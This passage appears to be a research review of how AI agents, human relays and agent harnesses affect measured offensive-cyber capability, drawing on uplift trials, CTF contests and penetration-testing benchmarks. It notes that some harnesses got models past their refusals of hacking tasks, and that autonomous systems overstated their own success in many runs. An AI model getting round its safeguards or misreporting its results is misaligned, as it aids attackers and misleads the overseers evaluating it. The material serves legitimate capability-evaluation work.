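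On the 11 tasks built from published real-world flaws, where help mattered most, the success rates for each stage work out to the following numbers of tasks:

| Stage reached | Agent alone | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Found the target | 11 | 11 |
| Identified the vulnerable application | 6 | 11 |
| Found the right flaw | 5 | 11 |
| Exploited it | 2 | 9 |
| Captured the flag | 1 | 9 |
| Submitted the flag | 1 | 8 |

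Working alone, the agent failed five tasks at the second stage because it relied on the port scanner's description of a service instead of connecting to the service to check. When a person set the stages, it failed none there. It then exploited nine of the 11 flaws, and missed one final solve only because it reached its step limit before submitting the flag. This suggests that GPT-4o already had much of the skill these tasks needed, and that poor direction kept it from using that skill. The agent's toolkit included all the exploits, so it only had to choose and configure them.

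However, informed help couldn't supply a missing skill. One database was open to attack through its update commands, but the agent kept repeating an attack meant for search queries. It failed to intercept traffic between two machines with or without guidance. In cryptography, it solved none of the four tasks without help and one with help.

In two experiments with GPT-4o on different targets, results changed by one subtask in 63 when a person took over the typing and by 43 percentage points when a person took over the planning. If the person in a relayed run does even a little planning, its effect could easily outweigh that of the delay. This is a concern for older scores. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* cites a demonstration of PentestGPT in which its author worked out unprompted that a firewall was blocking a tool, then wrote a script from a published exploit without asking the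 model.

### Does a relay hide more when the model is stronger?

The number of useful exchanges a model can have with the target may explain these results. A relay slightly slows each exchange and sometimes loses a little detail. A weak model gets stuck after a few useful exchanges, so this hardly affects it. A strong model can make use of hundreds or thousands, so the delays and lost details add up.

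The 2024 results fit the first half. GPT-4's chat solutions apparently needed one exchange each, and GPT-4o stalled at similar points with or without a relay. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* adds a useful comparison from the relayed side. It ran two models in the old PentestGPT under the same strict rules for the person, who gave the model five attempts at most steps and supplied the right command when it failed, so that every later step could still count. GPT-4o completed 52 of 152 steps and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B completed 65. Changing the model moved the score by about nine percentage points, while changing from a relay to an agent in Henke's tests moved it by less than two. (The two benchmarks differ, and Llama needed slightly different prompts, so this is only a rough guide to which factor mattered more.)

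The second half of the idea has much less evidence. Lovelace and colleagues found a larger gap than the earlier ones, and with a stronger model, which fits the idea. But the delay didn't cause that gap, and a better model in a better harness would have produced one even without a relay.

Their direct runs suggest that a relay would have hidden little of Claude's ability on these machines. If a run on Bob takes 100 commands, a person who added 23 seconds to each would lengthen the average run from 27 minutes to about 65, and Claude would still get root within an afternoon's test. The delay would matter only in a much longer attack. With 5,000 commands, the same person would spend 32 hours copying and pasting, and most testers would give up long before the end.

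The relay should matter most on attacks that a model can finish, but only after a great many exchanges. None of these studies tested a relay with a model and target of that kind. Enigma was a long target, but direct runs on it failed, so a relay could not have hidden any success there.

The performance lost by relaying commands through a person also may not grow with the model's ability, because the loss adds up with each exchange and a stronger model may need fewer exchanges for the same work. It can put fifty commands into one script, add checks for the likely errors, and ask the person to run it once. This is harder in interactive work, where the next command depends on output that nobody can predict. It would take an experiment to find out how far a model could compress an attack this way. The degree of compression would change the size of the relay's effect even if the model's skill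 stayed the same.

No study found so far compares relayed and direct runs while keeping everything else the same. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) calls PentestGPT's reliance on human execution a bottleneck that a later automated system would address, but this is a judgement about the design, not a measurement. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* controlled the relay carefully but included no direct run for comparison. Two studies of live contests, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* and Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, compared people using chatbots with autonomous agents on the same challenges. In both, the people made decisions as well as typing commands.

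Lovelace and colleagues propose running several models through one autonomous framework. This would separate the model's effect from the harness's, but it would not test the effect of having a human relay the commands. They could test that with what they already have. A script could replace the operator in the old harness, with Kimi attacking Bob and Tr0ll as before, and an operator could type Claude's commands in the new one.

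## What happened when people with chatbots and an agent faced the same challenges?

The research organisation RAND gave the same hacking challenges first to people with chatbots and later to an AI agent. Almost none of the people finished the harder challenges, while the agent solved every one in under an hour. The models also changed between the two studies, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that a person between the model and the terminal hides what the model can do.

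### The trial with people

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, commissioned the first study. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI. Participants in both groups attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

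On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated uplift in whole-chain completion was generally not statistically significant.

The AI may still have made a difference. Suppose that half the participants were novices, with about 39 in each arm. If roughly half of them finished a chain, AI would have to change the completion rate by about 23 percentage points for the difference to be twice its standard error. A trial of this size could easily miss a real improvement of 18 points. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed, so completion rates can't show whether AI got people closer to the end.

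Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than a boost at every step. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These ratios cover only people who finished, so if AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, the novice ratio understates how much time it saved.

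Half of the people with AI access (about 39) met at least one refusal, and 40% of those (about 16) needed three or more follow-up messages.

### The re-test with an agent

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a re-test of the same challenges, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The re-test used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model costs for all of them totaled less than $20. Participants in the trial had eight hours to work on the harder challenges.

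The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person watched the agent but stepped in only to work around processes that had hung. This is close to a direct run, since a program with a time limit could have done most of the person's work.

Researchers, not novices, ran the agent in the re-test, so the re-test did not directly test Sperisen and colleagues' conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. The researchers presumably knew that every challenge had a solution and roughly what progress should look like. A novice might give up on a slow run or fail to notice a stuck one. The challenges also had no defenders, who might have detected and stopped the attack. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include them.

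### Did the chatbots hide the models' ability?

Time spent copying and pasting can't explain much of the difference. Suppose an attack took the agent an hour and 500 commands. At the 23 seconds per command seen at the in-person CTF, relaying the commands by hand would add just over three hours, so the whole attack would take about half of the eight hours participants had.

The newer models are a much more plausible explanation. RAND changed the model and the setup together, leaving two combinations untested:

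| Models | People with a chatbot | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Nearly everyone failed the harder chains | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

The missing comparison is between the same model used as a chatbot and as an agent. RAND could run Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on the same challenges, probably for a tiny fraction of the trial's cost. If it solved the harder chains, the model already had the ability in 2025 and the participants failed to draw it out. If it got stuck, most of the improvement probably came from the newer models. The other missing test is to have people use Opus 4.6 through a chat window, preferably with one group who act only as relays.

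Some evidence from other challenges suggests that 2025 models could do more than RAND's participants got out of them. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) describes a contest in early 2025 where five of eight teams of autonomous agents solved 19 of 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* tested Opus 4.1, one of the models from RAND's trial, as an agent on 17 new CTF challenges. In the best of four harnesses, it scored 4,300 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it fifth among the human teams, but on average across the harnesses it solved only 35% of the challenges. RAND's harder chains may also have needed skills that these puzzles did not.

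Newer models can make it harder to tell how much human execution matters, as a biology trial shows. In 2025, chatbots failed to give novices a clear advantage in laboratory work, and one explanation was that text can't teach practical skills. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread the transcripts for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. A model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for assembling them, while a 2026 model got both right. Someone could read the transcripts from RAND's hacking trial in the same way. If a chatbot gave a command that would have worked and the participant never ran it, the participant hid some of the model's ability. If the command was wrong, an agent running the same model might have failed too.

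Refusals may also have held people back. They took up participants' time, and the agent evidently met fewer or got past them. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't wouldn't be enough to test this, because people who asked for more help also had more chances to be refused.

The two results also measure different things. The trial gives the share of people who finished a chain, while the re-test shows that an agent could solve each challenge at least once. By the re-test's standard, a chain would count as solved if a single participant had finished it with a chatbot. In one case, an agent built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. AI agents still solved that challenge, but the second agent spent less time and money than it would have on a fresh attempt.

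Finally, RAND's participants made their own choices rather than acting only as relays, and such choices can greatly affect the results. At the in-person CTF, players rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the assistant suggested, so they ran commands much as a relay would. But players with more experience using AI on security challenges succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little or none. Both groups had access to the same models, though some of the more experienced players probably also knew more about security.

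### Contests with both people and agents

The researchers at that CTF came closer than RAND to the missing comparison, because the players' chat assistant and the agents used the same three Claude models. The best agent, a commercial one running Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points and would have come second. It ran for about four hours and cost $95, while the contest lasted 24 hours. The researchers blame most human teams' lower scores more on poor prompts and missing context than on the models' reasoning.

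The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a larger budget each time, and the second-place result came from the best of 12 combinations of agent and model. The same commercial agent scored only 1,100 with Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model. People also solved about ten percentage points more of the reverse-engineering challenges than the agents did.

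Xi and colleagues found a similar pattern at a 2025 student contest with 16 challenges. The 17 teams that worked through a chatbot solved 2.7 challenges on average. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined both averaged 7.7. But teams chose their own approach, and building an agent takes skill, so the teams with agents may have been more skilled to begin with. The best chatbot team solved eight challenges, more than either agent team. The averages exclude the 16 teams that took part but made no valid submission with a solved challenge.

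A much larger contest, NeuroGrid, has a worse version of the same problem. The training platform Hack The Box ran it over 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams, counting every team that attempted at least one challenge. Of the AI-assisted teams, 73.3% solved something, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. (The report also gives the first figure as 87 of 120 teams, which is 72.5%.)

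The report's most prominent figure is that AI-assisted teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams. Hack The Box averaged the ratios for each challenge, so a challenge that very few people solved can raise the average a lot. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams solved 16%. Combining those rates with the share of teams in each group that solved anything gives a ratio of about 2.7.

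None of these ratios measures AI's effect on a team's performance, because Hack The Box did not assign teams to the two groups at random. The AI teams had to connect an agent to the platform, which probably put off casual entrants. The human-only event was separate, and a "team" there could be one person, as in diemoeve's *Neurogrid CTF*, which describes entering that event alone and finishing in the top four.

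The advantage shrank to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. AI may help weaker players more, but the advantage would also shrink if the human-only event had more casual entrants at the bottom. The top 5% comparison also covers only six AI-assisted teams and 48 human-only ones. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. But with eight times as many teams, the human-only group was likely to have a stronger best team even if the two groups were equally skilled overall.

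Even the figures for speed are unclear. Hack The Box reports that, among all teams that solved challenges, AI-assisted teams were 43% faster. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, which summarizes the same results, reports that they were slightly slower on average.

It's also hard to say what the people on the AI-assisted teams did. Hack The Box describes them as humans in the loop. 0ca (2025), who came fifth, reports in *Neurogrid CTF* that they solved nothing by hand. They only launched agents, watched for when the agents stopped, and encouraged them to try something else, according to the same account. 0ca began with a free model, which solved eight challenges, and then paid for stronger models. On the last day, OpenAI's coding agent Codex solved four more challenges, two of them rated hard. 0ca regretted not using the best models sooner, so 0ca's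 score partly reflects how much one person was willing to spend.

### An early attempt to measure both

Meta had already put both kinds of test in one report, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), in July 2024, when it released its Llama 3 405B model. The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each person spent an hour attacking one easy Hack The Box machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking another with a search engine and the model. The model had no connection to the terminal, so people copied and pasted between them. The model was unmoderated, which should have made refusals less of a problem than in RAND's trial.

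Novices completed 39 attack phases with the model and 32 without it, out of a possible 124 each time. Experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts), and no novice took full control of a machine. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine came first, but everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice alone could account for the novices' gain.

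The model's slow responses caused part of the delay. In a sample exchange, it took 37 seconds to write one answer, longer than the typical gap between a suggestion and its output at the later CTF. One participant also waited for complete answers instead of interrupting, so that the researchers would have a full record. Participants' opinions of the model had almost no correlation with the time they saved, although 71% of the novices felt that they had learned faster or more efficiently with it.

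In the autonomous tests, software ran Llama's commands and returned the output for up to 100 rounds. The target was a Windows server, and the model had a list of five leaked logins, one of which was real. Over 85 runs, it found open ports and services but failed at every attempt to exploit them.

Both halves of the report suggest that the model itself was weak, rather than that people had held back a strong one. But the people attacked easy Linux machines and the agent attacked Windows, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless. Wan and colleagues used a simple agent without advanced prompting, and they acknowledge that a better one might have done more.

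An automated test can still understate what a model can do. Amazon also combined automated tests with expert studies in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), but its automated test scored the model on a single response to each of 40 CTF challenges. The model couldn't run a command, read the error and try again, as it could have with a person relaying its commands, however slowly.

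### What uplift measures

For a given group of people, uplift is

$$U = S_{\text{people with the model}} - S_{\text{people without it}}$$

A capability test measures what the model could do in the best available setup. Its result can differ greatly from the uplift a person gets from the model. An expert who can already solve every challenge gets no uplift in the number solved, even from the strongest model. A novice may get none because the model refuses, or because the novice doesn't know what to ask. A model that can't finish any attack alone may still provide a lot of uplift if it supplies the one step a person was missing.

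In *Beyond Automation*, the 20 penetration testers who used the agent averaged 65.95 points, and another 20 with similar experience who worked without AI averaged 26.75, an uplift of 39.2. The agent alone scored 76. Using the uplift to measure the agent's ability would therefore underestimate it by almost half, because uplift leaves out what the people could have done without AI.

That uplift was also clear, unlike RAND's. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 matched pairs, and 13 of those with AI found something on the internal machines, compared with three of those without. The people with AI had an agent that ran its own commands and a newer model than the ones in RAND's trial, and all of them had some experience of penetration testing. Their decisions still mattered. In two cases, the model reported that it had run out of ways to get further. One participant accepted this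 and stopped, but the other told it to keep looking, and it went on to break into internal machines.

A government worried about unskilled criminals needs to know what they can do with the products available to them. Refusals, bad prompts and giving up early limit what such people achieve, so a test that removed these obstacles would overstate the danger. This is also why some developers word their capability thresholds in terms of uplift. A capability test is more useful for judging the threat from a skilled group that can build its own harness and get around refusals.

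RAND's trial showed what unskilled people could do with the chatbots of August 2025, but its findings went out of date when agents became easy to use. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a beginner breached 14 companies while the agents did the legwork, though the beginner left serious gaps in the work. One case can't show how often beginners succeed, because those who fail rarely make the news. Finding out what beginners can do with an agent would take a new trial.

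*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) offers a better design for such a trial. It compared novices with AI, novices without it, experts, and the models alone on the same biology benchmarks. A hacking trial could add a group of relays. Comparing their scores with those of the novices with AI would show whether the novices' own decisions raised or lowered their scores.

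## How much of the gap comes from the software around the model?

Removing the person from a relayed run usually means adding a new harness, the software around the model, which can change the model's score a lot by itself. On one set of 104 web hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored from 40% to 77% depending on the harness. Comparing an old relayed system with a new autonomous one therefore mixes the effect of the harness with the effect of the relay.

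### What a harness contributes

A model can only use the tools its harness offers. Many harnesses offer a plain command line. Others offer typed tools, where the model fills in named fields, such as an address and a port, and the harness checks the entries before building the command.

AI agents often struggle with graphical programs. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had AI agents and ten security professionals look for vulnerabilities in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Eight of the professionals found a web page that let them control Windows machines remotely. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness, struggled with the page's graphical controls and missed the flaw. A relay describing the screen might have got it past that point. But working from the command line also helped ARTEMIS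 break into an old server that the professionals had given up on after modern browsers refused to load its web page.

Agents also have trouble keeping sessions open. In tests described in *AEGIS* (2026), the agent OpenHands broke into a machine but lost its connection eight times over three runs. Each time it repeated the whole exploit, whereas a skilled tester would have switched to a more stable kind of session.

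Memory matters because models get worse as their context window fills. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. Their harness, PentestGPT V2, is an autonomous system built by several members of the original PentestGPT team. It stores machines, passwords and open sessions in a database and gives the model only the entries relevant to its current step.

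A harness can also divide the work among several copies of the model. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* compares three designs built around GPT-5 on 30 web challenges. The simplest uses one agent for everything, another adds an evaluator that can reject an action before it runs, and the most elaborate also adds a planner. Each design solved 19 challenges at least once in three tries. The extra roles made success more consistent, raising the number of successful runs from 45 of 90 in the simplest design to 53 in the most elaborate. They also cut the average cost per challenge from $0.90 to $0.59, but raised the time from under six minutes to over fifteen.

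Finally, a harness needs rules for when to retry and when to stop. On the university network, OpenAI's Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours by working in sessions. It summarised its progress at the end of each session and started the next with a cleared context.

### The same model in different harnesses

In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenCode and Pi, three general coding agents with no special features for hacking. The agents attempted the 104 challenges published by the security company XBOW, each a small web application with a hidden flag. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag before every run, so the model could not recite one from its training data. Each agent went through the whole set twice, with a limit of $0.75 per challenge.

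Codex solved 70 challenges in each pass. OpenCode solved 57 and then 54, and Pi solved 58 and then 46. Codex's lead over each of them was statistically significant in the first pass. Codex also cost more than twice as much per pass, partly because the other two stopped earlier on many of the challenges they failed.

Security instructions made Codex perform worse. It averaged 61 solves per pass with a detailed security prompt and 64 with a broader one. Both cost more than the default.

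Other researchers tested purpose-built hacking harnesses with GPT-5 on the same benchmark:

| Harness, all with GPT-5 | Challenges solved | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPT | 40% | Deng and colleagues (2026) |
| PentestGPT (original) | 42% | Deng and colleagues (2026) |
| Cochise | 43% | Deng and colleagues (2026) |
| VulnBot | 45% | Deng and colleagues (2026) |
| PentestAgent | 49% | Deng and colleagues (2026) |
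| Pi | 50% | Dhakal and colleagues |
| OpenCode | 53% | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Codex | 67% | Dhakal and colleagues |
| MAPTA | 77% | MAPTA's developers |

Three ordinary coding agents beat five harnesses designed for hacking. The difference may be larger than reported, because Deng and colleagues gave the best of three trials, while the coding agents' figures are averages of single passes. But the two teams had different spending limits and may not have faced quite the same challenges, since Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the targets before they would run.

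The older harnesses probably do badly because their designers worked around weaknesses that GPT-5 doesn't have. For example, the original PentestGPT summarises tool output to fit a small context window, and several of its successors split up the work because earlier models followed long instructions poorly.

Claude Code, a general agent, also did well in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*. It solved 19 of the 30 challenges, matching the best total of the purpose-built designs, even though it had only one try at each. Its success rate per run was 63%, against 59% for the most elaborate GPT-5 design. But Claude Code was running Claude Opus 4.5, not GPT-5, so the model may explain its success.

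The ranking was different on the live network. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in several harnesses and scored each finding for severity and technical difficulty. The professionals' totals ranged from 25.4 to 111.4.

| Harness, all with GPT-5 | Score | Valid findings | Submitted findings | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 6 | 11 | First 10 of 16 hours scored |
| Codex | 38.6 | 4 | 7 | Under 20 minutes |
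| CyAgent | 19.4 | 4 | 5 | Just under 2 hours |

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent, though it had six valid findings to CyAgent's four. Most of the score gap comes from what they found. The other harnesses mainly reported issues that a scanner would detect, while ARTEMIS carried out harder attacks.

Some of ARTEMIS's advantage over Codex may come from persistence. It had 30 times as long, and a short script telling Codex to keep looking might have closed part of the gap. 0ca did this by hand at NeuroGrid, telling stalled agents to try something else. A second version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 and beat nine of the ten professionals, but it used a mixture of other models, so the harness alone doesn't explain its lead over Codex.

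MAPTA, the best harness on the web challenges, scored nothing on the university network because it refused the task, as did Claude Code. ARTEMIS ran the same models without refusals, which suggests that its prompts and structure prevented them. On Cybench, a set of ordinary CTF challenges, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They had not expected ARTEMIS to help much there because its strengths are planning and long runs. A harness's benefit therefore depends on the target as well as the model.

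### Knowing an attack and carrying it out

A model sometimes describes the right attack but fails to carry it out, for example because it gets a command's syntax wrong. *PentestChain* (Patel, Almaiah and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "knowledge-execution gap", found mostly in small and mid-sized models, and says that typed tools alone can recover much of the lost performance. It credits this to a 2025 review by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, which it describes elsewhere as a catalogue of the field's metrics and testbeds. Experiments with particular harnesses give more direct evidence.

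For the V2 paper, Deng and colleagues read the records of 200 failed runs, 40 from each of the five older harnesses. They judged that in 42% of these runs the model had reasoned correctly about the attack but failed to execute it. This category also includes some gaps in knowledge, so the share of pure execution failures is probably lower. Adding documentation for the tools it lacked raised the original PentestGPT's score on the XBOW challenges from 27% to 38%. In V2, a layer of 38 typed tools raised the score from 54% to 68%. That layer also contains ready-made sequences of steps and searchable attack manuals, so the typed fields don't account for the whole gain.

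In a relayed run, someone who quietly fixes the model's syntax can recover the same points. The score would then look like one from a better interface, even though the model's commands were no better.

In the other 58% of failures, which were unrelated to tools, the model forgot a password it had found, committed too early to one line of attack, or kept scanning without ever attacking. These failures dominate long attacks, making up 79% of the failures on a simulated Windows network of five machines. On the short web challenges, by contrast, better tools resolved 68% of failures.

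*Incalmo* (2025) takes execution away from the model, which chooses high-level tasks that specialised software agents turn into commands. Leading models using existing techniques were largely unable to attack the multi-machine networks in a new 40-network benchmark. With Incalmo, even a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded on most of the networks, and the interface mattered more than the model's size. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15.

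It is debatable whether the model deserves the credit for this success. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) object that such a layer hides the syntax errors and failed commands that often stop real attacks. The objection is fair when measuring what a model can do unaided, but it matters less when estimating the threat from an attacker who can install the same software. That attacker would get the layer's benefits, but also its limits. On Lin and colleagues' university network, Incalmo stalled during early scanning because its list of possible tasks was too rigid, and it found nothing.

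In other tests, spotting the flaw was the harder part. The planner in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* identified the right kind of vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the agents solved 19 of those. Three of the four failures were cross-site scripting challenges, where the attacker's code has to run in someone's browser, and the paper attributes them to the lack of a browser. But in Dhakal and colleagues' tests, plain Codex with GPT-5 succeeded in about 72% of its attempts at challenges of this type, also without a built-in browser tool. Either those three were unusually hard or the missing browser is only part of the explanation.

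ARTEMIS also did better when told what to look for. Lin and colleagues picked four flaws that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave it hints of varying detail. It found all four at least once, but found one, a database flaw in a login page, only with the most detailed hint. The hints substitute for a human helper's guidance, and the results suggest that GPT-5 could already carry out attacks that it had not tried without them.

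### What a good plan adds

Mamun and colleagues tested planning directly. They had five models attempt two attacks on a simulated company network, both aimed at reading a protected file. In the expert-defined mode, a person supplied an ordered list of steps and a check for each one. In the self-scaffolded mode, the model wrote its own list. In the fully autonomous mode, it also had to explore the network. Software ran the commands in every mode.

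With the expert's list for the simpler attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each completed all nine steps. When the models worked from their own lists, GPT-5.1 completed two of ten steps. Sonnet completed 16 of 20 but never reached the file. Opus completed 19 of 20, failing only to obtain the administrator's password, and reached the file another way.

These results show that comparing percentages between modes can be misleading, since a model that writes its own steps is then scored on those steps. Mamun and colleagues also report only the best of several runs for each setup.

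The expert had solved both attacks by hand before writing the steps, so the steps drew on knowledge of the answer. In this respect, the expert-defined mode is more like the assisted runs in AutoPenBench than like a better harness.

Even with the expert's list, the best models completed only six of the harder attack's ten steps. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, a follow-up analysis, had five other models read the best runs and judge what had limited each one. In the simpler attack, the judges mostly cited execution when the expert supplied the steps and planning when the model wrote its own. This fits the idea that once a model has a good plan, its remaining errors are in the commands it runs.

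The pattern roughly reversed in the harder attack. When the models followed the expert's steps, the judges mostly blamed planning or a failure to change course, because the models assumed that passwords and permissions would work without checking them. When the models followed their own steps, the judges mostly blamed execution. All 20 judgments of the expert-guided runs on this attack found that the models did not meaningfully adapt after a failure. The judges often disagreed with one another, and no human checked their verdicts, so the reversal is just a reason to be cautious about treating planning as the only thing missing.

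### What more tokens and attempts buy

Mamun and colleagues also plotted the number of completed steps against the tokens spent, for the simpler attack with the expert's list. Each model's curve is its best run. The end points were:

| Model | Steps completed (of 9) | Tokens spent | Tokens per completed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 129,000 | 14,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 162,000 | 18,000 |
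| GPT-5.1 | 9 | 190,000 | 21,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 155,000 | 52,000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 63,000 | 63,000 |

Three curves reach the top and two level off. Gemini used more tokens than Sonnet but stopped after three steps. Without the expert's list, Sonnet used 1.25 million tokens on the same attack, nearly ten times as many as with it. It used about 260,000 of those on a single failed attempt to obtain a password, trying 15 variations on a few methods.

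A human relay who runs out of time therefore hides a lot of the model's capability if its curve is still climbing, but none if the curve is flat. The curves here cover only nine steps, so they can't show whether a stalled model would make further progress with a much larger budget.

Dhakal and colleagues' cost records also show that much of the money was spent on failed challenges. With GPT-5, Codex cost an average of $0.15 per solved challenge and $0.51 per failed one. With GPT-5.5, the averages were $0.44 and $3.47.

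Starting again is another way to spend a budget, and it worked quite well. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 challenges in each pass, but they were not the same 70. It solved 59 both times, 22 only once and 23 not at all, for a total of 81 across the two passes. If every challenge had the same chance of success and the passes were independent, the expected total would be

$$104 \times \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{70}{104}\right)^2\right] \approx 93$$

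If the model always solved the same challenges and always failed the rest, the total would have stayed at 70. The actual total is about halfway between 70 and the number the simple pass@k formula predicts, so a relay who only has time for one attempt would hide some of what GPT-5 can do on these challenges, but less than the formula predicts.

### Do specialised harnesses still matter?

Deng and colleagues make the strongest case for specialised harnesses. With GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode, PentestGPT V2 solved 85% of the XBOW challenges, while four older harnesses solved between 50% and 61%. On the Windows network, V2 took over four of the five machines, and none of the older harnesses took over more than two.

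Dhakal and colleagues argue that specialised harnesses should be compared with general coding agents such as Codex, not with older harnesses. Plain Codex with GPT-5.2 averaged 80%, about five points behind V2, while the best older harness was 24 points behind. MAPTA leads plain Codex with GPT-5 by just under ten points. In both cases, two Codex passes together solved more challenges than the specialised harness's published score.

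Even these leads are uncertain. Dhakal and colleagues compared their results with published ones for MAPTA and V2 rather than rerunning either system. With 104 challenges, the standard error of such a difference is roughly five or six points if the samples are independent, so neither lead is clearly more than chance. The real error should be somewhat smaller because the systems were tested on the same challenges. The V2 comparison also depends on V2's reasoning mode. Without extended reasoning, V2 scored 76%, about four points below plain Codex.

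Specialised harnesses may still be cheaper. MAPTA cost $0.21 per challenge, compared with $0.27 for Codex with the same model. Similarly, in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, extra roles saved money without raising the number of challenges solved.

Newer models have raised the plain agent's score. Codex solved 67% of the challenges with GPT-5, 80% with GPT-5.2 and 92% with GPT-5.5, slightly above V2's best result of 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. Dhakal and colleagues also raised the spending limit as they moved to newer models, but this explains little of the gain, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for no more than $0.75 each, while GPT-5 solved only 81 under that limit with two passes.

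Deng and colleagues agree that many older harness features lose their value as models improve. They report that the relative spread between the five older harnesses on XBOW fell from 44% with GPT-4o to 22.5% with GPT-5. The older harnesses all improved, but they did not really converge, because the spread in percentage points fell only from 12 to nine, and it was 11 among the four that they retested with GPT-5.2's extended reasoning.

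*Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) predicts a similar shift. Its harness restricts the model to a public catalogue of known attack techniques, which currently gives the best success rates in its tests and keeps smaller models from getting stuck in loops. But the restriction also rules out techniques that are not in the catalogue, so the paper argues that freer agents should do better in the long run.

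The plain agents have succeeded mostly on short web challenges, which typically take one to three steps. Memory and planning should matter most in long attacks, where the evidence still favours specialised harnesses. ARTEMIS beat Codex on the university network, although Codex stopped early. V2 did well on the Windows network, but Deng and colleagues didn't run a general coding agent there. A plain agent with a current model, told to keep working for ten hours, would be a much better test.

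### How much credit goes to removing the person?

When a new direct system beats an old relayed one with the same model, the gain has two parts:

$$S_{\text{new, direct}} - S_{\text{old, relayed}} = (S_{\text{new, direct}} - S_{\text{old, direct}}) + (S_{\text{old, direct}} - S_{\text{old, relayed}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new harness, and the second is the effect of the relay.

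With GPT-5 on XBOW, the original PentestGPT scored 42% and Codex scored 67%, a gain of 25 points. Suppose a strict relay had run PentestGPT's commands. The relay would explain the whole gain only if PentestGPT scored 67% when software ran its commands instead. The other four older harnesses scored between 40% and 49%. If PentestGPT matched the best of them with software running its commands, the relay would account for seven points and the new harness for 18. AutoPT, which needs no person, scored two points less than PentestGPT, so the relay's share could easily be zero.

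*From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares PentestGPT with two autonomous harnesses on 20 known software flaws, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. It lists PentestGPT as relying on a person to execute its commands. Keeping the models the same rules them out as the cause of any difference in results, but the harness still changes along with the person's involvement.

Yu and colleagues also found that the three systems' reports of their own success were unreliable. The systems reported success in 132 of 360 runs, but a manual check confirmed only 69. In many of the unconfirmed runs, the evidence did not support the claim or the system had guessed the answer. A test that relies on such reports can show a gain from automation where there is none. Hidden flags largely prevent this if the scorer checks the flag itself.

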